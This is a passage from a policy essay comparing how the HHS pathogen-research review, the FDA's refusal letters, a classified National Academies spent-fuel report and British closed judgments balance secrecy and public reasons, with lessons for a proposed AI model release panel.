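HHS has changed its account of the third project, a network of influenza research centres that NIAID referred for review in 2019. On an earlier version of the page, HHS wrote that the review group had found some of the enhanced-pathogen research acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIAID had decided to spend the money on other approaches. GAO and the Congressional Research Service gave similar accounts. HHS now writes that the group found the enhanced-pathogen parts "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed".

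Both statements may be true, since research that needs extra safeguards is not acceptable as proposed. But a reader of the old page would think the reviewers had found the research acceptable and NIAID had been more cautious, while a reader of the new page would think the reviewers had found it unacceptable. A dated ruling, even a short one, would have made clear what the group decided.

The public knows least about the fourth project, which consisted mainly of work with enhanced pathogens. NIAID referred it in 2024 and funded none of it. HHS does not name the project, the applicant or the criterion the project failed. It says that proposal information is not public "because the work was not funded", a reason that would apply to any unfunded proposal, whether or not the work was dangerous.

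HHS may also have withheld the project's name for security reasons. If the project was novel and frightening, naming it would have revealed which idea US government experts considered too dangerous to fund. But HHS could have named the criterion the project failed without identifying the project. If the group had found that a safer method existed, or that the institution was not equipped for the work, publishing that finding would not have helped someone who wanted to misuse the research but did not know what it was. It would also have shown later applicants what kind of weakness leads to a refusal.

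### Whom the secrecy protected

Officials gave several reasons for confidentiality, and only some of them concern misuse.

| What HHS withheld | Reason | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of how someone could misuse the research | They might guide a misuser | The public |
| Laboratories' security requirements | Secrecy keeps the laboratories secure | The public |
| Research plans before an award | Rivals could steal them | Applicants |
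| Reviewers' criticisms | Reviewers would be less candid in public | Reviewers, and perhaps the quality of the review |
| Reviewers' names | Staff have received threats | Reviewers |
| The project refused in 2024 | NIAID did not fund it | The applicant, and perhaps the public |

HHS withheld the whole review, but the misuse argument supports removing only certain passages. It doesn't support hiding how many reviewers disagreed, what benefits they expected or how they judged a laboratory's safety record.

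The applicants' interest in keeping their plans from rivals is real, but it weakens over time. Rivals can learn a project's topic once the NIH lists the award, and most of the rest once the results appear. NIAID's support for both projects approved in 2018 has ended. HHS could now publish its reasons for approving them, leaving out the passages on misuse and laboratory security, with little harm to the researchers.

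The argument that secrecy protects reviewers is harder to dismiss. HHS officials told GAO that agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022), published in the conservative outlet The Federalist, quotes a letter from House Republicans who had asked for the reviewers' names. HHS gave them some of the names in confidence because of "personal security concerns". According to the letter, the group's chair, Chris Hassell, the only member HHS had publicly named, agreed that the process needed more transparency.

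The threats justify withholding names, but the group could have published its members' fields of expertise, and someone outside HHS could have checked the full list for conflicts of interest. Members may speak more candidly if their individual remarks stay private, but a ruling can still give the group's conclusion and the objections to it without saying who raised them.

### What the auditors and advisers recommended

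In January 2023, GAO judged P3CO against five standards that it also uses for nuclear safety and found shortcomings in two of them, transparency and the ability to review all the relevant research. GAO also could not establish whether the review group had the technical expertise it needed, because HHS disclosed too little about the members.

The information HHS gave the auditors revealed nothing hazardous. For example, the review group judged whether an institution could work safely partly by how well it had followed safety rules in the past. The chair said that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise. Anthony Fauci, then head of NIAID, had defended the system in 2019, telling the New York Times that everyone wanted "outsiders who were experts" to vet this research, and "so we got a system". The reviewers came from outside his institute, but they worked for HHS, which was funding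 the research.

GAO recommended that HHS share non-sensitive information about the reviewers' expertise and about how they apply the criteria. HHS could do this by describing its general procedure well, without giving reasons for any particular decision. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open after an update from HHS in March 2025.

Wolinetz (2020), in *Charge to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, scheduled two reports, the first on security and transparency and the second evaluating the policies. In 2022 the government revised the assignment to focus on the evaluation. That autumn, the NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022) began by finding that the definition of a pandemic pathogen was too narrow, because it left out pathogens that were not highly virulent but could still do severe damage if they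 spread widely.

The NSABB was still discussing the balance between transparency and security when it met on 27 January 2023 (NSABB minutes, 2023). That day, the board endorsed its report with minor changes and sent it to the HHS Secretary (NSABB, *Virtual Meeting*, 2023). Lipsitch (2023), in *Enhanced PPPs, DURC, and a unified framework*, had told the board that the draft's language on transparency was "weak and nonspecific".

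He was only a little happier with the policy that the White House issued in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he gave it an A minus for clarity but said "the transparency is far from transparent," because the public would still not get detailed information about the research under review.

### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the White House guidance behind P3CO. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only might have such an outcome can receive federal funding if a new review body first finds that it falls outside the ban.

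P3CO's reviewers asked whether a project's benefits justified its risks. The new reviewers must decide whether a project meets a definition. A footnote tells them to weigh potential benefits, such as help in developing medicines, against the potential harm, so the question is less factual than it looks. If the body announced only that a project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, readers could not tell whether it had found the risk small or had decided that the benefits outweighed a large risk.

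The policy also counts information hazards as a possible negative consequence. The body could therefore object to a project because of what people might learn from it, which is probably the hardest kind of objection to explain in public.

The new arrangement is better than P3CO in some respects. One body will serve all the federal agencies that fund such research. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls outside it. P3CO's group had no power to look for projects that an agency had failed to refer.

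The government calls the panel an "independent third-party review body", although the funding agencies set it up and its members will include officials. The panel must "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify who will receive the names. Making them public would answer one of Inglesby and Lipsitch's main complaints, while giving them only to the agencies would leave outsiders no better informed than before.

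The body must also report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, sensitive information about identifiable people, or legitimate intellectual property. The first two grounds can cover protection against misuse, while the other three protect companies, researchers and officials. The body does not have to mark its omissions, say which ground it relied on or let anyone outside the government check them, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an omission concerns a danger or a trade secret.

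The policy does not require published reasons for individual cases. A table of how many projects the body had recommended and rejected would appear to satisfy the duty to report. The funding agencies must also write annual reports on the research the body has reviewed, but these go to senior White House officials. The White House science office may review a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the policy consistently, but it does not have to publish its findings.

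The timing is also far from what Inglesby and Lipsitch proposed. The body should normally finish a review within 90 days, so an agency could fund a project months before the annual report mentions it. The policy neither requires nor forbids the body to publish a gist of its reasons with each recommendation.

The agencies must establish the body by 18 October 2026, 90 days after the date of the policy. Meanwhile, federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains suspended. The body will write its own charter, procedures and criteria. The policy does not require it to publish them, whereas the eight criteria used under P3CO were public.

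## Drug regulators' redacted documents and refusal letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. It belongs to the same department as the reviewers of pathogen research, but it publishes far more of its reasoning. It publishes much of its staff's analysis when it approves a drug, but it used to keep its reasons for refusing one private and leave the company to explain what had happened. Since July 2025 it has published hundreds of refusal letters, with interruptions, and drug companies have objected to how it redacts them.

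### What the FDA publishes about a drug

The FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice on some applications. The agency's reviewers and the company each write a briefing document for the committee, and the FDA posts public versions before the meeting, so anyone can read the case for and against a drug before the agency decides. The committee's vote does not bind the FDA.

When the FDA approves a drug, it posts a review package on its Drugs@FDA website. The package includes medical and statistical reviews in which agency staff describe the company's trials and analyse the results. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* explains how researchers compare these reviews with the published literature to find unpublished trials, or results that were reported differently in journals. Outsiders can therefore use a redacted package to check the evidence, although the FDA has sometimes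 posted the documents late.

If the FDA cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter*. The letter lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them, so it contains most of a reasoned ruling. But FDA regulations prohibit the agency from disclosing even that an unapproved application exists, as its former chief of staff Jungman points out in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* (2025). The public usually saw a letter only if the FDA later approved the drug. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusal, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

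The legal grounds for redaction are much the same for all these documents. Freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private information about people. FDA rules define confidential commercial information as valuable business information of a kind that companies customarily keep to themselves. A company may mark the passages in its submissions that it thinks qualify, but the FDA decides what to remove.

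### When only the company speaks

Securities law requires companies to tell investors important news, so many announce a refusal in a press release. For years these releases were often the only public account of the FDA's reasons. FDA researchers, who could read the confidential letters, compared them with the press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015), published in the medical journal *The BMJ*. The study covered all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, note that 48 of these were for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics, which come from living sources.

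The researchers looked for press releases on company websites, through search engines and in the US securities regulator's database. They divided the letters and releases into statements in seven subject areas and checked which of the FDA's statements the companies had repeated.

The releases matched 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14 percent. In the two most important areas, they matched 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked (16 percent) and 22 of 150 about its safety (15 percent), according to *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that the companies issued no release for 18 percent of the letters, and that 21 percent of the releases contained nothing that matched the letter. Peter Lurie, who led the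 study, told The Rheumatologist that most findings linking a drug to higher mortality went unmentioned. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) points out that no company published the letter itself.

Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete, so the 14 percent does not mean that most of what they said was false. Investors and patients could hardly detect an omission without seeing the refusal letter.

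The count gives a minor defect the same weight as a fatal side effect, and even a fair summary of a long letter would leave out many statements. But if the companies had cut only trivia, they would have repeated the safety statements much more often than the rest, and they did not. The researchers worked for the agency whose letters they used as the standard, and outsiders could not check their matching while the letters stayed secret.

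Companies could disclose even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to review an application because it is too deficient. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave.

The FDA's silence mattered most when other experts had publicly supported a drug. Of the 61 applications in the BMJ study, 35 went to an advisory committee, and the committees favoured approval for 18, according to a table in Pink Sheet (2015). The public could learn that outside experts had favoured those drugs, but not why the FDA disagreed. A release panel that announced only its refusals would have the same problem, because a developer could say that the panel had raised a few technical concerns, and the panel could not correct it without breaking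 secrecy.

### The letters since July 2025

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish complete response letters when it issued them. The FDA did not act, and industry objected that the letters contained confidential business information. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, also considered publishing them but decided against it. He later wrote that the obstacle was the staff needed to redact the letters, "never industry objections", as Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts.

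On 10 July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters and called it "radical transparency". All concerned drugs it had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) observed in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority were already in review packages on its websites. The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to publish future letters promptly, with the companies' names, after removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal private information.

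The collection had grown to nearly 350 letters by May 2026, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found from the letters that more than half of the refusals involved manufacturing problems. Later applicants can learn from this to take more care with manufacturing.

Readers can now also compare a company's account with the agency's. After the FDA first refused a melanoma treatment from Replimune in July 2025, the company's chief executive said the two sides had agreed on the design of the confirmatory study. In its second refusal, in April 2026, the FDA wrote that its advice had been consistent since March 2021. The law firm Debevoise warned companies that investors and enforcement agencies might use such discrepancies against them (*FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response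 Letters (“CRLs”)*, 2026). Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter when it announced a refusal in February.

Companies seem to be disclosing more, but the evidence is mainly the impressions of financial analysts. One analyst told BioSpace that she had not seen a formal quantitative study (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). Repeating the 2015 count on the new letters would be a better test.

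A published refusal letter gives only the regulator's side of the argument, and the refusal may not be final. Capricor Therapeutics accused the FDA of misinterpreting its data on a muscular dystrophy treatment, and complained that the agency had published the letter without warning the company. The FDA refused Replimune's treatment twice, including in an April letter, but approved it in August 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

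### The dispute over redaction

The FDA writes the complete response letter, so the company cannot mark the confidential passages in advance. Officials had once considered letting companies review the proposed redactions and appeal, but concluded that they lacked the staff. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* reports Jungman as saying that the agency solved this problem under Makary by giving companies no chance to review or appeal. She also said that an FDA employee who released confidential information might be criminally liable. Redacting too much would carry no comparable risk, which is a reason to expect heavy redaction.

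An unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA on 20 April 2026 (Rodel, Rubin and Runsten, 2026, *Engaging With FDA's New Complete Response Letter Policy*). It wanted the FDA to notify manufacturers before publishing a refusal letter and give them 10 days to object. It complained that several published letters contained confidential details, and that one to Immedica Pharma had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval.

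Others think the FDA removes too much. *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*, a consumer newsletter, suggested that the agency could narrow what it treats as confidential commercial information. Analysts complain that redactions leave room for conflicting interpretations and that minutes of FDA meetings with companies remain private. Experts quoted in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* raised a different concern, questioning whether a health regulator should supply information to investors.

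The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April, and Makary left in May. The health department confirmed the pause in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reported, and the FDA posted 14 more letters within days. The agency has tried to strengthen its legal position by asking Congress for explicit authority and planning a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* gave October 2026 as the target for proposing the rule. Even if the FDA adopts it, companies could dispute what the agency may reveal from a letter.

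On 2 October the FDA restated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing the BMJ study to say that companies had left out 85 percent of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns. On 12 November the trade journalist Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused publication of complete response letters again. Applicants in late 2026 therefore could not be sure whether the FDA would publish their letters.

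### Trade secrets and hazards

The FDA's three grounds for redacting the letters protect companies and private individuals, and none of them concerns misuse. AI companies also redact their reports for commercial reasons, so a release panel would have to deal with both *trade secrecy*, which protects a company from its rivals, and *hazard secrecy*, which protects the public from people who would use the information to do harm.

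An official deciding whether a passage deserves trade-secret protection has to ask whether the company keeps the information private and whether a rival could profit from it. The company knows the most about this, so it makes sense to let it propose redactions, as the petition asked, and to have an official reject the excessive ones. The company can also give up the protection, as Disc did by publishing its letter. If the official wrongly publishes a passage, the main harm is usually that the company loses money.

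Keeping hazards secret requires judging how much a passage would help someone do harm, beyond what they could already find. The developer knows its model well but may know little about the people who might misuse it. It might also call an embarrassing test result dangerous in order to hide it, or want to publish a dangerous one because it makes the model look capable. The developer cannot waive the protection, because other people would bear the harm. Specialists in the relevant danger who have no stake in the release should decide what to remove, and someone else should check that they are not removing too much.

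A company's secret also loses most of its commercial value once rivals know it, but an attention hazard can remain after the information is public.

The complaint about Immedica's letter shows why a panel ruling on AI models can't use the same test as a drug regulator. The petitioner objected that competitors could learn from the letter how to win approval. The FDA had advertised much the same effect as a benefit, because other developers could avoid "common missteps" and bring treatments to patients sooner. A regulator can reasonably decide that better drugs are worth some loss to the first company. If a passage in a panel's ruling showed readers how to get dangerous help from a model, no such benefit would offset the harm. The panel would need to withhold the passage and find another way to give developers and the public what they needed from it.

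A panel should therefore give its reason for each redaction, such as safety or commercial confidentiality. Otherwise a developer could get commercial information removed as if it were hazardous, and readers would question the omission less than they should.

### Where the comparison fails

Someone who reads that a drug did not work, or that a factory failed an inspection, usually learns nothing that would help them hurt anyone. The FDA can therefore publish much of its evidence and most of its inferences, which are the parts of a ruling that a release panel would find hardest to publish. Its experience is good evidence that a regulator can explain refusals in detail while protecting some commercial secrets, but much weaker evidence about whether a regulator can safely explain a danger that readers could exploit.

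A refused drug also stays off the market no matter what the FDA writes about it. The defects described in the refusal letter mostly concern that one drug, whereas a way around one AI model's safeguards might work on other models.

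## Reports and judgments with classified annexes

The FDA writes one document and removes passages before publishing it, but some other bodies write two versions, one for authorised readers and one for the public. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, did this for a study of how terrorists might attack nuclear waste, and British judges do it when they rely on secret evidence. These bodies withhold material mainly because publishing it would be dangerous, so their cases are closer to a release panel's than the FDA's are.

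### A secret report and its public version

Spent fuel, the used fuel from a nuclear reactor, is so hot and radioactive that operators keep it in a pool of water for about five years before they can seal it in casks of steel and concrete. Casks are expensive, so operators tended to buy them only when their pools were filling up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a group of independent scientists warned that an attack on a pool could start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl" (Wald, 2005, *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes*).

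Congress asked the National Academies for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public, according to the Academies' *Summary for Congress*. The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004. The public version came out on 6 April 2005, almost nine months later.

The Academies spent much of that time arguing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear plants. The commission was badly placed to be neutral because it had helped pay for the study, the committee had criticised its analyses, and the Academies were supposed to agree on the public text with it.

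The Academies sent the commission a draft of the public version in November 2004, and the commission objected to releasing it. One of its officials told Wald that the problem was "aggregation", meaning that the draft contained no secret facts but a reader could piece together something useful from its contents. This worry is reasonable, and an editor who checks a text one passage at a time will miss the problem. But the objection is also easy to abuse, because an official can raise it without identifying any sentence that should be removed. The Spokesman-Review's *Report challenges N-storage* noted that some officials who had seen the document suspected the commission of suppressing embarrassing criticism.

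### The rebuttal that came out first

In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending their version to members of Congress. A few days later, on 14 March, the commission's chairman, Nils Diaz, sent several lawmakers a rebuttal of the classified report, and the commission made the rebuttal public. The public could not read the study itself for about another three weeks.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairman Diaz wrote in his covering letter that some of the committee's advice lacked "a sound technical basis" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005). His example was the finding that moving fuel out of the pools earlier "would be prudent". In the enclosed report, the finding was only that the commission might decide earlier movement would be prudent at some plants, depending on the results of a separate analysis for each one. Diaz left out that condition, so someone who read only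 his letter would have thought the committee was urging an expensive change that it had only raised as a possibility.

William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, told Wald that the commission's description of the report was incomplete and "less than accurate". Two of the study's peer reviewers and one of its authors agreed, but said they could not discuss the contents because the report was still classified. One of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, thought the committee had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage, and found it "peculiar" that the commission said it had. The Spokesman-Review also reported that the committee wanted the government to speed up the removal of fuel.

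A careful reader could have found the missing condition by comparing Diaz's letter with its enclosure, but only because the commission printed the finding, which it did not have to do. When the only public summary of a secret report comes from an organisation that the report criticises, readers have good reason to distrust the summary, and the people who could correct it may not be free to speak.

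The two staffs settled the dispute on 30 March, the day after the commission gave the Academies the results of a further review, according to a letter from Diaz (2005) to a congressman. In May, Diaz told another congressman, Edward Markey, that the published report contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version the commission had reviewed. Markey called the commission's objections "unreasonable" in *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (Office of Edward J. Markey, 2005). If Diaz was right, months of argument removed rather little information. The objections may still have had some basis, since on the aggregation theory a small cut could matter a great deal, but outsiders had no way to tell.

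### How the wording changed

The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the book edition of the public version, opens with a note to readers. According to the note, the public version contains every finding and recommendation from the classified report, but the committee "slightly reworded" some of them and removed other information that might help terrorists. The committee still considered the public version an accurate summary. The note does not list which findings the committee reworded.

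Only cleared readers can compare the two versions directly. The best public substitute for the classified text is the commission's rebuttal, which restates the findings one by one and marks in brackets where it moved material to a secret attachment. However, the commission may have shortened or altered the findings when restating them.

| Subject | Commission's restatement, March 2005 | Academies' public version, April 2005 |
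|---|---|---|
| Security improvements since 2001 | Plants have made a number of improvements | The same, but the commission gave the committee too little information to judge whether they work |
| Whether an attack on a pool could cause a large release of radioactivity | Withheld entirely | It could under some conditions, with details in the classified report |
| Attacks that the commission should study further | Two broad kinds of attack, with details in the secret attachment | A reference to the classified report |
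| Moving fuel to dry storage earlier | Might be prudent at some plants, depending on further analysis | Much the same |

The second row matters most because it contains the study's central warning. The commission withheld the whole finding in March, and three weeks later the National Academies published it with only the details missing. Withholding it had probably protected very little. Directly below the gap, the commission commented that a fire causing a large release was extremely unlikely, so readers could guess what the missing finding was about, but they saw the commission's reassurance without the warning it answered.

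The National Academies' public *Findings and Recommendations* keep the questions that the commission should answer, such as whether rearranging the fuel in a pool would prevent a fire, but refer readers to the classified report for the attacks that needed more study. The commission had already named the broad kinds of attack in March. Leaving them out in April achieved little, since anyone could read both documents. An organisation that worries about aggregation has to consider everything published on the subject, including its own letters.

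The first row is harder to interpret. The commission may have cut the complaint about itself, or it may have restated only the opening of the finding, or the committee may have added the complaint later. The commission did acknowledge at the end of its rebuttal that the committee had not received everything it had asked for, and explained that staff had supplied more in February.

### Whether readers could judge the advice

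The public version explained that the committee had studied "maximum credible scenarios", the physically realistic attacks of each type that would do the most damage if they succeeded. The committee admitted that some would be very hard to carry out and that an attack would not necessarily release any radioactivity. The commission preferred scenarios based on past attacks or on its own judgement of what terrorists might try, and it argued that studying unrealistic ones would mislead the public about the risk. An outsider can take a side in that argument without knowing what any of the scenarios were.

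The committee also disclosed the weaknesses of the evidence. Nobody had validated the computer models for this purpose, so the committee could not predict how large a release would be. Earlier analyses had covered only a few plant designs, which might not be typical. Most of what a critic would want to know about the quality of the evidence was therefore public.

The committee recommended two prompt measures: rearranging the fuel within the pools, and providing water sprays that would still work if the building was damaged. It thought operators could probably rearrange the fuel at every plant at little cost. A reader can see why such a cheap precaution might be worth taking without knowing exactly how an attack would work. The sprays would cost more, and some plants might not need them, a question the committee left to a later study of costs and benefits.

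Readers could reasonably have accepted the advice about rearranging the fuel, but they couldn't judge how serious the danger was. The committee thought that a successful attack was difficult but possible, the commission thought that a large release was extremely unlikely, and the evidence that might have settled the disagreement was secret.

The committee could explain so much in public partly because it was recommending cheap precautions and more research. These are sensible over a wide range of risks, so the case for them did not depend much on the secret details. A release panel, however, has to say yes or no, and its answer may depend on the very evidence it can't publish.

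Readers also had to take the accuracy of the public version largely on trust. It names the committee's members and 15 outside reviewers, but the National Research Council explains that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft. The Council and the committee themselves vouched for the summary's accuracy. Their assurance is weaker than an outsider's but stronger than the commission's would have been, because the Academies had been pressing to publish and had no obvious reason to hide a distortion caused by the cuts.

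### Who could read the annex

The National Research Council committee also found that secrecy was hindering efforts to make the fuel safer. Plant operators have to carry out security improvements, but industry representatives told the committee that information mostly flowed from them to the commission and not back. The commission said in its rebuttal that it was arranging security clearances for three to five people at each reactor site and giving cask manufacturers redacted versions of the analyses of their own designs.

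Members of the public had complained too. According to the National Research Council, commission staff answered that sharing the information could help terrorists and that the public had no "need to know" it. The committee agreed that information useful to terrorists should stay secret, but it considered sharing information with the public essential in a democracy if people were to trust the commission as a regulator. It thought this could be done without revealing how an attack might be carried out.

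A later National Academies study found that the commission and the industry had made good progress on the prompt measures. Outsiders could follow up on the recommendation because it had been public, even though much of the supporting evidence was still secret.

### Open and closed judgments

British courts have developed more exact rules for writing a decision in two versions. In a *closed material procedure*, the court considers evidence and arguments, usually from the government, that another party is not allowed to see or hear. The judge may then write an *open judgment* for anyone to read and a *closed judgment* that is withheld from the excluded party and the public.

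Judges accept this reluctantly. A party's right to know and answer the case against it is so basic that, under an earlier ruling, courts may use the procedure only where Parliament has authorised it. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013) sets out the conditions that would normally make it compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. There must be weighty reasons for secrecy, and the judge must be unable to decide the case fairly without the material. The excluded party must receive as full a summary as circumstances permit. An independent lawyer, called a *special advocate*, must see everything and be able to challenge the evidence and the need for secrecy.

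The duty to give a gist comes from *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. AF was under a control order, a set of restrictions the government could impose on people it suspected of terrorism. Lord Phillips held that a person under such an order must be told enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. The government could withhold the details and sources of its evidence. But if the open case consisted only of general assertions, and the government relied solely or decisively on closed material, which the person could not see, the trial would be unfair, however convincing that material was.

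Judges can assess a gist by whether it lets the person answer the allegation, more than by its length. A suspect told only "You are involved in terrorism" can only deny it. If the government alleges that he attended a particular meeting, he may be able to show that he was somewhere else, even if he never learns who reported him.

### The rule in *Bank Mellat*

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. The order effectively shut down the bank's British business, and the bank challenged it in court. Mr Justice Mitting heard some of the Treasury's evidence in a closed hearing and dismissed the challenge in June 2010. He wrote an open judgment and a much shorter closed one.

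He referred to the closed judgment twice in the open one. In the first passage he accepted that a former customer of the bank had helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme, partly because the UN Security Council had listed the company and partly for reasons in the closed judgment. The bank could see his conclusion, the public evidence for it and that there was also secret evidence. In the second he relied on closed reasons for a similar conclusion about another customer.

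The Court of Appeal read the closed judgment and found no need to refer to it. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the Treasury asked the justices to read it too. The special advocates, who had seen it, said this was unnecessary. The justices were sceptical, but the Treasury's lawyer told them that a closed session could affect the result, and they could not rule that out without reading the judgment. A bare majority agreed to a closed hearing, which lasted about 20 minutes.

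Lord Neuberger, the court's president, wrote afterwards that there had been "no point" in reading the closed judgment, because nothing in it could have affected the court's reasoning. He also disclosed that it contained findings supporting two views in the open judgment besides the two Mitting had marked. The omission did the bank no harm, because nobody had challenged those views on appeal, but the bank could not have known from the open judgment that secret findings supported them.

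Lord Neuberger drew several conclusions from the experience, including two about how to write a judgment. He wrote that it is "highly desirable" for the open judgment to identify every conclusion that the judge reached wholly or partly because of closed material, and to say that the judge has done so. The judge should also say as much as possible about that material and what it contributed. This is guidance rather than an absolute duty, but if the judge follows it, readers know which conclusions they can check for themselves and which they have to take on trust.

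When a judge marks a conclusion in this way, by referring to closed reasons for a finding about a company, the company learns that the government has secret evidence about it. The Supreme Court evidently thought this disclosure was usually acceptable. A similar disclosure by a release panel might do more harm, because a mark beside one kind of misuse would show readers where the panel had found its most dangerous evidence. A panel that used the rule might therefore sometimes have to mark a broader conclusion than a judge would.

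Lord Neuberger also thought a closed Supreme Court judgment would be very unlikely to contain any point of general legal importance. Closed evidence is normally about the facts of one case, so the court should be able to explain the law in the open judgment. Similarly, a release panel should rarely need to hide the test it applies.

Lord Hope dissented on the closed hearing. He thought that Parliament had not authorised the Supreme Court to hold one, and that if judges weakened the right to know the opposing case, others would try to weaken it further. The case gives his worry some support, because the Treasury's request led the court to exclude a party from its own appeal and the court gained nothing from it. The bank won anyway, as New Law Journal's *Iran bank wins sanctions case* reported.

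### When the government writes the summary

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests for national security surveillance. It sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. Its judges decide what surveillance law allows, so their opinions can matter to many people.

Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, must review for declassification every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The director must then publish as much of the opinion as practicable, with redactions if necessary. In 2024, Congress required officials to complete each review within 180 days of starting it.

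The law also lets the director waive publication if he or she decides that even a redacted opinion would endanger national security or expose intelligence sources or methods. The director must then publish an unclassified statement by the Attorney General summarising the court's interpretation and, as far as security allows, the context in which the question arose. The statement must make clear that the Attorney General wrote it and that it is not part of the court's opinion.

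The fallback is better than silence, because citizens at least learn how the court read the law. But the Attorney General heads the department whose lawyers argue the government's side. A summary from that office might leave out an awkward qualification, much as Diaz did when he summarised the Academies' findings. Readers can learn from the compulsory label that this might have happened, but not what is missing. A British open judgment is more reliable in this respect, because the judge who made the decision also writes the public account.

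A release panel could avoid the problem by writing its own gist. If it only advises a government, it should also have the right to publish a correction when an official summarises its advice badly.

### Deciding on the open record alone

A court can also refuse to base any part of its decision on secret evidence, as US courts did in the TikTok litigation. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and ByteDance sued, and the government defended the law partly with classified evidence that the companies' lawyers could not read.

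In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law and said it had relied on the public record. The Supreme Court upheld it too in January 2025, and said that its holding and analysis were based on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the court had declined to consider evidence hidden from one side.

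Readers of these opinions can follow the whole argument. Critics can argue that the evidence was too thin without being told that the real evidence is secret. The British justices had hoped for something similar. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* quotes their undertaking to try to avoid relying on closed material and, if they had to use it, to give the bank and the public as much detail as they properly could.

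The American courts could rule without the secret evidence more easily because they did not have to assess the danger from scratch. They gave substantial weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive on national security, so they had less to establish from the public evidence. A release panel that runs its own tests on a model has no earlier judgement to defer to.

Leaving out secret evidence can also mean leaving out an important question. Another Academies committee reported in 2006 on the transport of spent fuel. The Las Vegas Sun's *Terror threat not weighed in assessing nuke waste* reports that the 16-member committee had not fully considered terrorism because some members lacked the clearances for classified briefings. Nevada officials, who opposed plans to ship waste to their state, said the study therefore did nothing to ease their concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission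 disputed a newspaper's claim that it had refused to share classified information, and pointed out that the study was originally about safety.

A release panel could more easily justify a refusal than an approval from the open record alone. One good reason is enough to refuse a model. If published tests show that it fails, the panel can rely on them and leave its confidential results out of the argument, although it should still read those results in case they favour the developer. To approve a model, the panel has to be satisfied that there is no good reason to refuse it, including any in the confidential evidence. It can't honestly approve a release on the public record while ignoring a confidential test that went badly. At most, it can state that it read the confidential evidence and found nothing that would change the result, as Lord Neuberger did with the closed judgment.

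### How far the comparison with courts holds

Closed courts keep evidence from a party to the case. A release panel would mostly have to keep evidence from the public instead, since it can usually show the developer the evidence about the developer's own model.

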